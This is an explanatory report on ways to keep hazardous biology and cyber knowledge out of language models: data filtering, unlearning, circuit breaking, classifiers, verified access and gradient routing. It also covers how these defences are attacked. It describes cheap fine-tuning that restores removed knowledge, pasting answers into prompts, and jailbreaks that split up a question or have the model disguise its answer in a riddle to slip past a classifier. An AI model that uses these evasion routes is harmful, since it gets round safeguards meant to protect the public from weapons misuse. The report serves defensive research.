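O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by training them on 24,453 papers on biothreat subjects. They went through the set twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps (a step is one update of the weights). In earlier work, defences added after pretraining had mostly failed within a few hundred steps. The team reports that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as long.

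They also ran the same amount of training on Wikipedia articles about unrelated subjects. This quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defence added after pretraining, but didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. Such articles can't teach a model much virology, so if training on them restores that knowledge, it must have been in the weights all along.

Rathi and Radford measured durability by training each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a finished model's activations on hazardous text towards a random direction. In their 1.8-billion-parameter models, restoring medical knowledge took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking, and 13 times as many after token removal. The RMU model started with the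 highest loss, about three times that of the token-removal model, but most of that gap disappeared within a couple of training steps.

So a high loss before an attack is a poor guide to how long the ignorance will last. The 1.5 for document filtering is also much smaller than the factor of ten that O'Brien and colleagues found, although they dropped whole documents too. The two teams used different subjects, model sizes and unlearning methods, and one measured exam scores while the other measured loss, so it's hard to say which difference matters most.

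### Recovery for under 80 dollars

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published less encouraging results. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that read sequences of amino acids instead of words. These models are trained to fill in hidden amino acids. Biologists use them for tasks like predicting how a mutation will affect a protein.

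The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Their strictest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives, 4.8% of the entries in the database. The filtering was selective, with loss on non-viral proteins staying within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's at every size. It also had a larger effect on larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as unfiltered models at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

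The effect varied across virus families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three-quarters of the added loss in the largest model. The unfiltered model performed best on that family, so its performance there had the most room to fall. For several other families, the predictions about mutations hardly got worse.

The team then trained the filtered models on the proteins they had removed. The table shows how much computing the filtered models needed to match the unfiltered model at predicting viral sequences. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Maiwald and colleagues give the price for the largest model, assuming 4 US dollars an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, and the other prices use the same rate.

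| Parameters | Computing needed | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

Restoring the ability to make predictions about mutations took less compute, at 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs in the largest model. Recovery slightly reduced performance on non-viral proteins, but the loss was far smaller than the performance gap that recovery closed.

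### Why one study finds resistance and the other doesn't

The two results are closer than they sound. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. For the attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter biology models, that gives

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.05 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}$$

or about 13 exaFLOPs. The attack that O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resisting therefore used about as much computing as the one that restored the largest protein model. Maiwald and colleagues price it at about 50 dollars.

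Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to compare the cost of an attack with. Filtering is far more durable than earlier defences, but it is still cheap to attack. O'Brien and colleagues point out in their discussion that anyone able to run 100 training steps could almost certainly run thousands at little extra cost. Their training runs stopped at 10,000 steps, so full recovery might cost more than 50 dollars, but probably not enough to deter anyone who had got that far.

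Data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Maiwald's team had everything the filter had removed, and most protein sequences are in public databases. The attack on the biology models used fewer than 25,000 papers, whereas the strict filter had removed roughly 35 million mostly harmless documents from the main stage of training. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the bottleneck. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands. The $200,000 is only a rough guide to an attacker's costs, because it also paid for exam questions that an attacker wouldn't need. But real weapons data should be harder to get than the fairly harmless papers in WMDP.

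Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding and preparing data out of their estimate. They also found that a model mostly had to train on a viral family to get good at predicting its sequences, which suggests that restricting access to the most dangerous data could help. But their largest filtered model recovered 63% of the performance it had lost on viral proteins after training on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only. The unfiltered model also improved with this training, so a gap remained. Related data that a filter allows can apparently restore some of the lost ability, while unrelated encyclopedia articles can't.

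The studies also tested different abilities. A model can fill in a protein sequence from statistical patterns, but to answer an exam question it needs facts it can state. Nobody has shown that either ability is easier to recover than the other, and neither test measures the ability to cause harm.

The cost of recovery may become an obstacle in larger models. It rose three- to sixfold between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, roughly in proportion to the 4.6-fold increase in size. If that trend continued, recovery in a 300-billion-parameter model would cost up to about 8,000 dollars, which a small group could still afford. But the cost rose more steeply over the previous step up in model size, and the team trained only one model of each kind, so the true figure at that scale could be very different.

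### Suppressing the subject during training

If ignorance is this easy to repair, a developer might try to make the subject harder to learn. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biothreat papers with either subtle or glaring errors, then adding the false papers to the final stage of training. The models seemed to learn the real subject slightly more slowly under attack, but the false papers often raised their scores on the hazardous exam, perhaps by making them more familiar with the vocabulary. The team concluded that this was no better than filtering alone.

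A simpler method did better. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, a November 2026 study from the Swiss university EPFL, removed the most medical documents from a training corpus, which came to 20% of its tokens. Then, once every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took a single step in the wrong direction on the most medical of the documents they had removed. In simplified form, the step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\text{med}}(\theta)$$

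where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\ell_{\text{med}}$ for its loss on medical text, $\eta$ for the usual size of a training step and $c$ for the strength of the suppression. Ordinary training has a minus sign where this has a plus. The model therefore gets worse at predicting medical text every so often, while it goes on learning everything else.

The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model then needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

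| Parameters | Document filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token removal | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, DETER needed about 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone, and its advantage grew with each increase in size. Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression and a stricter token filter for the largest models, so the last row isn't perfectly comparable with the others. DETER raised general loss by only 0.01. It raised loss on biology exam answers by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for document filtering and 1.01 for token removal.

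In absolute terms, though, all of these defences are very weak. The 2.09 million tokens equal 0.01% of those used in pretraining, and processing them would cost about four cents at Maiwald's prices. These are small models, and the test may also make the attack look easier than it is. The unfiltered model was trained on educational web pages, while the attacker trains on medical papers, so part of the fall in loss could come from learning how medical papers are written. A model might then reach the target before it had recovered much medical knowledge. The same doubt applies to Rathi and Radford's measurements, which used the same source of papers.

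Exam-style questions partly avoid this problem. On those, DETER was still ahead of document filtering at the end of a longer attack, but token removal had caught up with DETER. Combining suppression with token removal is an obvious next step, which Glarou and Jaggi leave to future work.

Their results also make the factor of 13 less certain. Both teams compared token removal with document filtering, which makes those results the fairest to set side by side. Rathi and Radford's ratios imply that removal multiplied the tokens needed by about nine at 1.8 billion parameters, while Glarou and Jaggi found a factor of 2.2 at 1 billion. Differences in model size and filter quality may explain some of the gap, but a developer shouldn't count on the larger number.

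Nobody seems to have tested how suppression affects refusals. It might help the model tell medical text from other text, because a model trained to predict medical text badly has to treat it differently. But it might also make the model worse at telling a harmless medical question from a dangerous one, since each suppression step trains it to predict all the sampled medical text badly, whether or not the text is dangerous.

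### Pasting the answer into the prompt

Further training takes hardware and some skill, but anyone can paste a page into a prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biothreat papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from each. The questions were supposed to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. (The scores appear only in a chart.)

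This is to be expected, because filtering removes knowledge of a subject but not the ability to read. A model trained without virology can still find the answer to a question in a paragraph on virology.

How worrying this is depends on what else the model can do with the text. If anyone with the abstract could easily answer a question, a model that answers it tells the user nothing they couldn't have read for themselves. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about search tools, which a person could use without the model. An attacker would get more from a model that combined several technical papers, identified what they left out and adapted their methods to the equipment at hand. That takes background knowledge, which a filtered model lacks. A strong enough model might also learn the background from the supplied text, but these 6.9-billion-parameter models are too weak to show whether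 it could.

### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking did stop the models from using the supplied text. It is a form of fine-tuning that adds a small set of extra weights at several layers and trains them to do two things. On harmless text, they should leave the model's activations as they were. On hazardous text, they should turn the activations until they are at right angles to the original ones:

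$$h_{\text{new}} \cdot h_{\text{old}} \approx 0$$

The later layers then receive something they can't interpret, so the model can't give a useful answer. This works on whatever the model is processing, so it doesn't matter whether the information came from its weights or the prompt. It also only requires the model to distinguish hazardous text from harmless text, which filtered models can do.

Filtering and circuit breaking fail in different places, which is the main argument for using both:

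| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on harmless text | No effect | Defence soon fails | Not reported |
| Further training on hazardous text | Resists far longer than circuit breaking | Defence soon fails | Perhaps slightly better than filtering alone |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Model uses it | Model can't use it | Model can't use it |
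| Further training, then answer supplied | Defence fails | Defence fails | Defence fails |

The last row is the most important for open-weight models. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood further training combined with supplied text, probably because the training weakens the circuit breaking and the text then provides the knowledge the model lacks. Such an attacker doesn't have to restore the model's knowledge of the subject fully, so the effort required for full recovery overstates how much filtering protects against them.

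Combining the defences also had a smaller benefit. When the prompt included 16 worked questions and answers, filtered models scored higher on the hazardous exam than models with circuit breaking. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models removed this weakness.

### Models that search

Supplied text is a more serious problem when the model can search for it. Without a search tool, the user has to know which document they need and find it, which already takes some expertise. A model with search can turn a vague question into several queries, read the results and use them to write better queries. It may be slow at first because it doesn't know the technical terms, but the first few pages it reads will often contain them. The user may read only the model's summary and never see a hazardous document.

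Rathi and Radford raise this as a reason that filtering might stop working in very capable models, which could learn from a few examples that a search tool provides. They also see an advantage for the developer, because a model that has to work out a subject from documents must do a lot of its reasoning in writing. A program that monitors the model then has much more text to check than if the model gave a short answer from memory.

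That only helps a developer who runs the model on their own servers, where they can monitor its reasoning and block pages before the model reads them. With an open-weight model, the user chooses the search tool and can leave out the monitor. A filtered open-weight model connected to the whole web is therefore much less ignorant in practice than its exam scores suggest.

### Would the model still refuse?

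These experiments don't test whether a filtered model that has also been trained to refuse still does so when given the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues' models had no chat training, so they hadn't been taught to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained theirs to refuse, but tested them only on questions without that text.

Giving the model a page about botulism could make it either more or less likely to refuse. If the model refuses because the words are unfamiliar, the page should make refusal more likely, since it contains many more unfamiliar words than the question does. But a good explanation also puts those words in plain language. The user can also ask for something ordinary, such as a summary of the third paragraph, which chat models learn to provide. And with the answer on the page, the model should be less likely to give the stock response that Kang and colleagues' models gave to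 unfamiliar questions.

The outcome might depend on the filter. After token removal, technical words may still trigger refusals, while a document-filtered model, which was trained on more of them, would probably answer more readily. Rathi and Radford's refusal test could check this with a small change. Each health question would come with a paragraph from an encyclopedia, and each general question with a paragraph on its own subject, to check that the model doesn't refuse every question with text attached.

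If the refusals did fail, the developer could add examples with hazardous text to the refusal training. But the model would then also refuse to explain a hospital letter that a patient pasted in, or to summarize new vaccine guidance for a nurse. These tasks require little medical knowledge from the model, so they are among the few ways a filtered model could still help with a removed subject.

The extra examples would not help an open-weight model much either. Further training can weaken refusals even when the new data has nothing to do with them, as Maini and colleagues found with school mathematics. An attacker who trains a filtered model on the missing subject would probably remove most of its refusals without trying.

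The ability to use supplied text can be an advantage when a model stays on the developer's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep the removed material in a database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. A trusted virologist would then get answers from the same filtered model that refuses everyone else. The provider would have to remove circuit breaking for trusted users, because it would also stop the model from using the database.

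## Can classifiers and verified access supply the distinctions the model lacks?

A provider who connects a virology database for only some users is already making part of the decision outside the model. A separate classifier can identify whether a question is about virology or network intrusion, and the provider's account records can show whether the person asking is a virologist, so the filtered model doesn't have to work out either.

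If the provider has removed virology and network intrusion, the arrangement might work like this:

1. A user sends a question, and a classifier that knows both subjects labels it virology, intrusion or neither.
2. A program looks up the label and the user's account in a table of rules.
3. Depending on the rule, the filtered model answers, the system declines with a referral that suits the subject, or the question goes to another model that knows the subject.
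4. A classifier checks the answer as the model writes it, since a harmless-looking question can lead to a hazardous answer.

| Label | Ordinary user | Verified virologist | Verified security analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | Decline, suggest a biosafety officer | Pass to a model that knows virology | Decline, suggest a biosafety officer |
| Network intrusion | Decline, suggest an incident-response team | Decline, suggest an incident-response team | Pass to a model that knows intrusion |
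| Neither | Filtered model answers | Filtered model answers | Filtered model answers |

The classifier can know as much virology as it likes, because all it ever gives out is a label.

### How hard the classifiers are to get past

The best evidence comes from Anthropic's classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. The developers trained both on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of harmful and permissible kinds of content, so they could cover a new threat by changing the list and generating more examples.

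*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways around this version. Attackers could scatter pieces of a question across a computer program and tell the model to reassemble them. They could also have the model disguise its answer. In one illustration, a user asks in a riddle how to capture "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift", and the model, without naming any chemical, explains how to make hydrochloric acid. A classifier that sees only the answer can't tell what it is about.

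The team's solution was an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt. This was expensive, so they put a cheaper check in front of it. In the final version, a linear probe on the protected model's own activations scores every exchange, and about 5.5% of traffic scores high enough to go on to a larger classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

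and refuses if $z$ is too high.

Training the probe was awkward because each example had a single label, harmful or harmless, while most of the words in it could have come from either kind. The team averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens at a time, then weighted the loss at each position $t$ by

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'})}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. Positions where the probe finds nothing harmful hardly count, so the training doesn't push it to call an innocent opening sentence harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily. (The same weighting might be useful to anyone who repeats the neurology test.)

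To test each system, the team had people search for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table shows costs relative to the first row.

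| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Of these, answered all eight | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

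The reduction in computation is large and convincing. The evidence on robustness is weaker because it depends on a handful of successful attacks. If the last system were no better than the first, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The team also changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests. Expert testers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. Still, more than 1,700 hours of attempts on the last system produced one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

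Even a successful attack makes the model less accurate. Two attacks that split up the question and disguised the answer lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of very difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

A classifier that refuses few queries overall can still be a nuisance to microbiologists, because few queries are about anything close to weapons and the refusals may be concentrated among them. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, estimated that 0.85% of queries concern pathogens. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, the system would refuse about one pathogen question in 17 if all the refusals fell on those questions. This is only a rough upper limit, because the two figures come from different samples.

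### One rule for each subject

Anthropic's classifiers look for harmful content across all four kinds of weapon together. To give a virologist access to virology alone, a system would also have to label the subject. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of a system that comes closer to this. A fast classifier first decides whether content is related to biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then examines only the content that is.

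Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, built a filter with separate rules for separate topics. They convert each example of a forbidden question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for questions with similar meanings. They group similar examples and have a language model write one plain-English rule for each group. They can then discard the examples and keep only the rules and the centre of each group.

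A new question with embedding $e$ goes through two checks. The system computes its average distance from the $k$ nearest centres $c$:

$$d = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{c} (1 - e \cdot c)$$

If $d$ is above a threshold, the model answers as usual. Otherwise, a language model checks whether the question falls under the rules for any of the nearest groups. This second check is meant to let through harmless questions that resemble forbidden ones.

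The table gives the share of questions refused on the three parts of WMDP and on MMLU, the general exam. The comparison method prompts the same language model to classify whether a question belongs to the forbidden subject.

| Judging model and method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, ICCU | 96.0% | 94.3% | 95.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, simple question | 47.0% | 59.6% | 75.7% | 28.4% |
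| Llama-3-8B, ICCU | 96.8% | 97.1% | 93.4% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, simple question | 39.5% | 63.7% | 32.8% | 14.5% |

These are good results for small models. The 3% on MMLU may be more harmful than it looks, because the false refusals are probably concentrated in the few of the exam's 57 subjects that are close to the forbidden ones.

The table also doesn't show that the filter can distinguish the three subjects. Pan and Wang measured these rates with the rules for all three switched on, so a biology question refused under a chemistry rule would count as a success. One rule the system generated from the biology examples covers instructions for making hazardous "chemical or biological agents". A provider who wanted to give someone access to biology but not chemistry would have to split that rule in two. This is easy to do because the rules are ordinary sentences, and the provider can edit,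 delete or switch on each one separately.

The judging models in these tests had learned the subjects through ordinary training. A filtered model would probably be poor at judging questions on subjects it had never learned, so the provider should use a separate model as the judge. This rules out the cheaper version of ICCU, which puts the rules in the model's instructions and has it judge and answer the question in a single step.

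Both teams protected models that still hold the hazardous knowledge. Cunningham and colleagues guarded Claude models, and ICCU leaves the model's weights unchanged. Their figures are therefore for safeguards that have to stop every hazardous question, because any that gets through reaches a model that may be able to answer it.

### Deciding who may ask

Even a classifier that labels every question's subject correctly does not determine who should get an answer. Wybitul gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Both a vaccine researcher and someone who wants to modify a virus to escape immunity might ask this. An attacker can also break a plainly harmful request into a series of such questions, each of which looks innocent.

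Wybitul proposes that providers refuse these grey-zone questions by default and answer them only for users who pass the check for that category. In his illustration, anyone can ask about basic biology, but users must prove their identity to ask about protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR and hold a biosafety certificate to ask about viral surface proteins. The response can also depend on the classifier's confidence. The provider would refuse a clear match and tell the user which check they need, but might answer a doubtful one with extra logging and review.

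Verified access is hard to object to for questions that models already refuse, because honest users can either accept the refusal or prove who they are and get an answer. Its safety depends on whether the check is strict enough to keep attackers out.

Verification adds a burden for questions that models now answer. Wybitul sets an upper limit on that burden by considering a crude system that requires verification for every question about pathogens, which gives the 0.85% mentioned above. He compares this with the roughly 0.5% of queries that Constitutional Classifiers refused by mistake at the time. That comparison is out of date, since the newest version mistakenly refuses a tenth as many. But a single identity check, which costs the provider under two dollars, is a much smaller burden than a refusal every time.

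Wybitul acknowledges several weaknesses. Experts would have to divide each field into pieces and rate the risk of each, and some dangerous projects may consist entirely of pieces that harmless work also needs. Nobody had tested any of his suggested methods for sorting content into risk categories. A classifier also has to be fast, so it is often less capable than the model it guards, and attackers can exploit the difference. Certificates that exist in only some countries would shut out legitimate researchers in the others. Linking people's legal identities to their questions also creates a risk of surveillance and leaks.

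Credentials are also weak evidence of a user's intentions. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the report includes five cases of work that could have supported biological weapons, all by working scientists. Anthropic banned their accounts but said it couldn't assert that they intended harm. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* adds that the company found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity.

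One of the cases was a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* reports that details in the application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but that the work was meant for a military research institute. An identity check would probably have let these people through, and a check for a biosafety certificate might have too. But some of them had got around regional blocks, which a proper identity check might have caught.

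So verification is most effective against misuse by the general public, which is the threat Kyle O'Brien had in mind, and least effective against trained people with a laboratory, who could do the most harm with an answer.

### Different safeguards for different users

Developers already vary access in this way, though more crudely than Wybitul proposes. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that its generally released models have safeguards, including classifiers, while some outside organisations test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. After incidents in outside testing environments, Anthropic asked each of these organisations to commit to best practices. A developer that relaxes safeguards for a trusted group has to rely on that group's own precautions.

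A developer can also restrict access to a whole model. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi describes how Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos only to cybersecurity firms, under a programme called Project Glasswing, because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. This approach suits a model whose danger lies mostly in one subject, but it is less precise for a provider with several hazardous subjects, since a firm that gets the model for one of them may get the others as well.

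Anthropic's broad restrictions on Claude Fable 5 in biology are another case of uniform refusal, applied from outside the model, which may well be able to answer.

### Eleven months with the classifiers off

Exemptions can also go wrong by accident. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its risk report that its classifiers for biological weapons had not been running on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges.

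The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received the alerts that might have revealed the problem. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have been hired before April 2026.

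Afterwards, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers to find weaknesses. According to *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, from the French technology site Clubic, staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly worrying misuse, only a handful of conversations with a possible dual use.

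This is reassuring up to a point. Constantin notes that a red-teaming job would have given an attacker the access they needed, so the red-teaming transcripts are where an attacker would be hardest to spot. If the 30 were a random sample of the 378, and five of the 378 came from an attacker, the reviewers would have had about a two-in-three chance of missing all five. The check also covered only what people typed, and Cunningham and colleagues had shown that attackers can hide a question from a classifier that sees only the prompt. But contractors who met no filter had less reason to disguise anything.

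Clubic reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible", and now thinks it more likely that there are similar gaps it doesn't know about.

### Putting a filtered model underneath

A lapse like this would matter less if the model behind the classifiers had never learned the subject, but how much less depends on the filter. The weapons filter that Chen and colleagues tested at Anthropic removed only about a third of a model's advantage over guessing, so contractors could still have learned a good deal from that model. They could have learned much less from a model filtered as strictly as O'Brien and colleagues'.

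Filtering also changes which mistakes are dangerous. Suppose ordinary users ask 1,000 hazardous biology questions and the classifier misses 40 of them, which is ICCU's rate with Qwen. If the provider has only one model and it knows biology, that model receives all 40 questions and may answer them. If ordinary users can reach only a filtered model, the same 40 get a refusal or a useless answer. Access to the model with the knowledge then depends on the provider's account check, and the classifier's mistakes mostly lead to a wrong referral.

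On a hosted service, an exchange classifier covers a weakness of filtering. A filtered model can still use hazardous text that someone pastes into the prompt, but the classifier checks both that text and the answer. The provider can also turn the classifier off for a trusted virologist without changing the model.

A filtered model can't help even a verified virologist with the removed subject. The main drawback of verified access is therefore that the provider has to train, run and guard a second model that knows the subject, or else connect a database. The provider's account check can also fail. Clubic describes an incident in April 2026 in which contractors at a data-labelling firm exploited a flaw to get a key to Mythos Preview, then an unreleased model. Anthropic closed the gap within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but the access had been open for several weeks and the warning came from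 outside the company.

More subjects make this harder. With four removed subjects there are 16 possible combinations of what a user may have, and Wybitul rejects separate models as impractical for this reason. A provider could manage with two, one filtered and one complete, and rely on classifiers to keep each verified user of the complete model to their own subject. But then only a classifier stands between the virologist and everything the complete model knows about network intrusion. (Modules that a provider can switch on for each user might avoid the choice.)

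The classifier that needs the least compute, Cunningham and colleagues' probe, may not work as well on a filtered model either, because it relies on the activations of the model it protects. In a filtered model, these should still separate removed subjects from kept ones, so the probe could probably pick out questions for the second classifier. But it would be much worse at telling a dangerous virology question from a harmless one, and its score makes up more than half of the combined score. The provider could reduce the probe's weight, or replace it with a small external classifier that uses about eight times as much compute. The increase would be manageable. The original Constitutional Classifiers added 23% to the compute needed to run a model, and if that figure also holds for the first row of the table, the replacement would raise the added compute from under 1% to about 6%. Neither Cunningham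 and colleagues nor Pan and Wang tested their systems on a filtered model, so how well the pairing works is still a guess.

These controls don't help once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the classifier, the rules or the account check. ICCU's rules are just as easy to leave out, since they sit in front of the model or in its instructions. The filtering stays in the weights until someone trains the subject back in, but the filtered model gives the same refusal for everything. A developer who wants to release open versions of a model with different subjects available in each has to build the separation into the model itself.

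## Can one training run give separate control over each subject?

The most direct way to control each subject separately is to train a filtered model for each capability profile, meaning each set of subjects that a user or a version of the model may have. Four optional subjects allow 16 profiles, which would take 16 training runs, and a fifth subject would double that to 32. The developer would also have to keep every model running, including the ones that hardly anyone uses.

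### Teaching a subject back

Rathi and Radford suggest a cheaper approach, in which the developer trains one filtered model for the public, then trains a copy of it further on the removed text for trusted users. They expect this further training to be fairly efficient for the developer but still expensive for an attacker.

They cite the experiment described earlier, in which filtering worked much less well if it started late. That experiment shows how much a model keeps from early exposure to a subject, but it doesn't test whether a model that missed the subject can catch up at the end. The two halves of the suggestion also conflict, because the developer's retraining and an attacker's fine-tuning are the same operation. The developer's main advantage is having all the removed text. Maiwald and colleagues had the same advantage, and they restored their largest protein model for less than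 80 dollars.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of retraining with their own method. They trained a small model on children's stories with some topics left out, then trained a separate copy on each missing topic. Each copy was slightly better at its topic than a model trained on all the stories from the start, but worse at the other stories, because the retraining used part of a fixed compute budget. So retraining can restore a missing subject, at least at this scale, but each profile still needs its own copy of the whole model.

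### Confining a subject to part of the model

In ordinary training, almost any piece of text can change almost any parameter, so knowledge of a subject ends up spread through the model. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, limits this spread. For each piece of text, training computes a gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to lower the loss. Gradient routing lets text on a chosen subject change only a reserved set of parameters. The developer can later set those parameters to zero, which should remove most of the model's knowledge of the subject.

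The original version blocked gradients partway through the network. This also distorted the updates to parameters that were supposed to learn, and it let some of the subject into parameters that were supposed to stay free of it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, fixed most of this with a variant called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. It computes the whole gradient as usual, then discards the part it doesn't want:

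$$\nabla_\theta = \{\nabla_{\theta_{\text{forget}}},\; 0\}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ is the reserved set, and the 0 applies to all other parameters. A language model is a stack of blocks. Each block has attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. In their largest test, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in every block.

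| Label on the text | Reserved parameters while the model reads | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen subject | On | Only the reserved ones |
| Other subjects | Off | All the others |
| No label | On | All |

The middle row gives the model practice at working without the reserved parameters, so that deleting them later does little damage.

For this test, the team trained models of 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows the compute penalty, or how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly. A negative figure means the model did better than the unfiltered one.

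| Subject tested | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

SGTM removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and did much less damage to the neighbouring subjects, but it had the 5% penalty on general knowledge (Shilov and colleagues give 6% elsewhere). The penalty is larger compared with the weak filter, because the compute saved by filtering out biology went to training on more general text. SGTM's general knowledge is what the weak filter would have reached with about 14% less compute.

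The removal was also about as durable as filtering. The SGTM model returned to the unfiltered model's loss on biology after further training on 92 million tokens of the subject, compared with 85 million for the weak filter, 92 million for the strict one and 13 million for RMU, the unlearning method described earlier. The SGTM model and both filtered models therefore needed more than half as much biology as the original training data contained, which was about 137 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model of similar size needed only 0.12 million tokens of medical papers. The two teams fine-tuned in different ways, but a gap of about 700 times adds to the suspicion that Glarou and Jaggi's test partly measured how fast a model picks up the style of medical papers.

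One SGTM run could in principle produce two models, a complete one for trusted users and a safe one with the reserved parameters deleted. In the standard set-up, though, even the complete model had little knowledge of biology, with a penalty of 85%, because labelled biology articles could change only the tiny reserved part. Shilov and colleagues then enlarged that part and let biology text change some shared parameters too. The complete model's penalty fell to 30%, but the safe model's was 88%, compared with 95% for the weak filter. The safe model therefore kept as much biology as 12% of the compute would teach, rather than the filter's 5%. Even with a single subject, a developer has to trade the quality of the complete model against the safety of the other.

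### One module for each subject

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects with gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. This is the design with removable parts that Anthropic described in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. Instead of reserving part of the existing network, they add a small extra MLP for each subject beside the ordinary one in every block. The ordinary MLP, called the core, is always on. The blocks then compute

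$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

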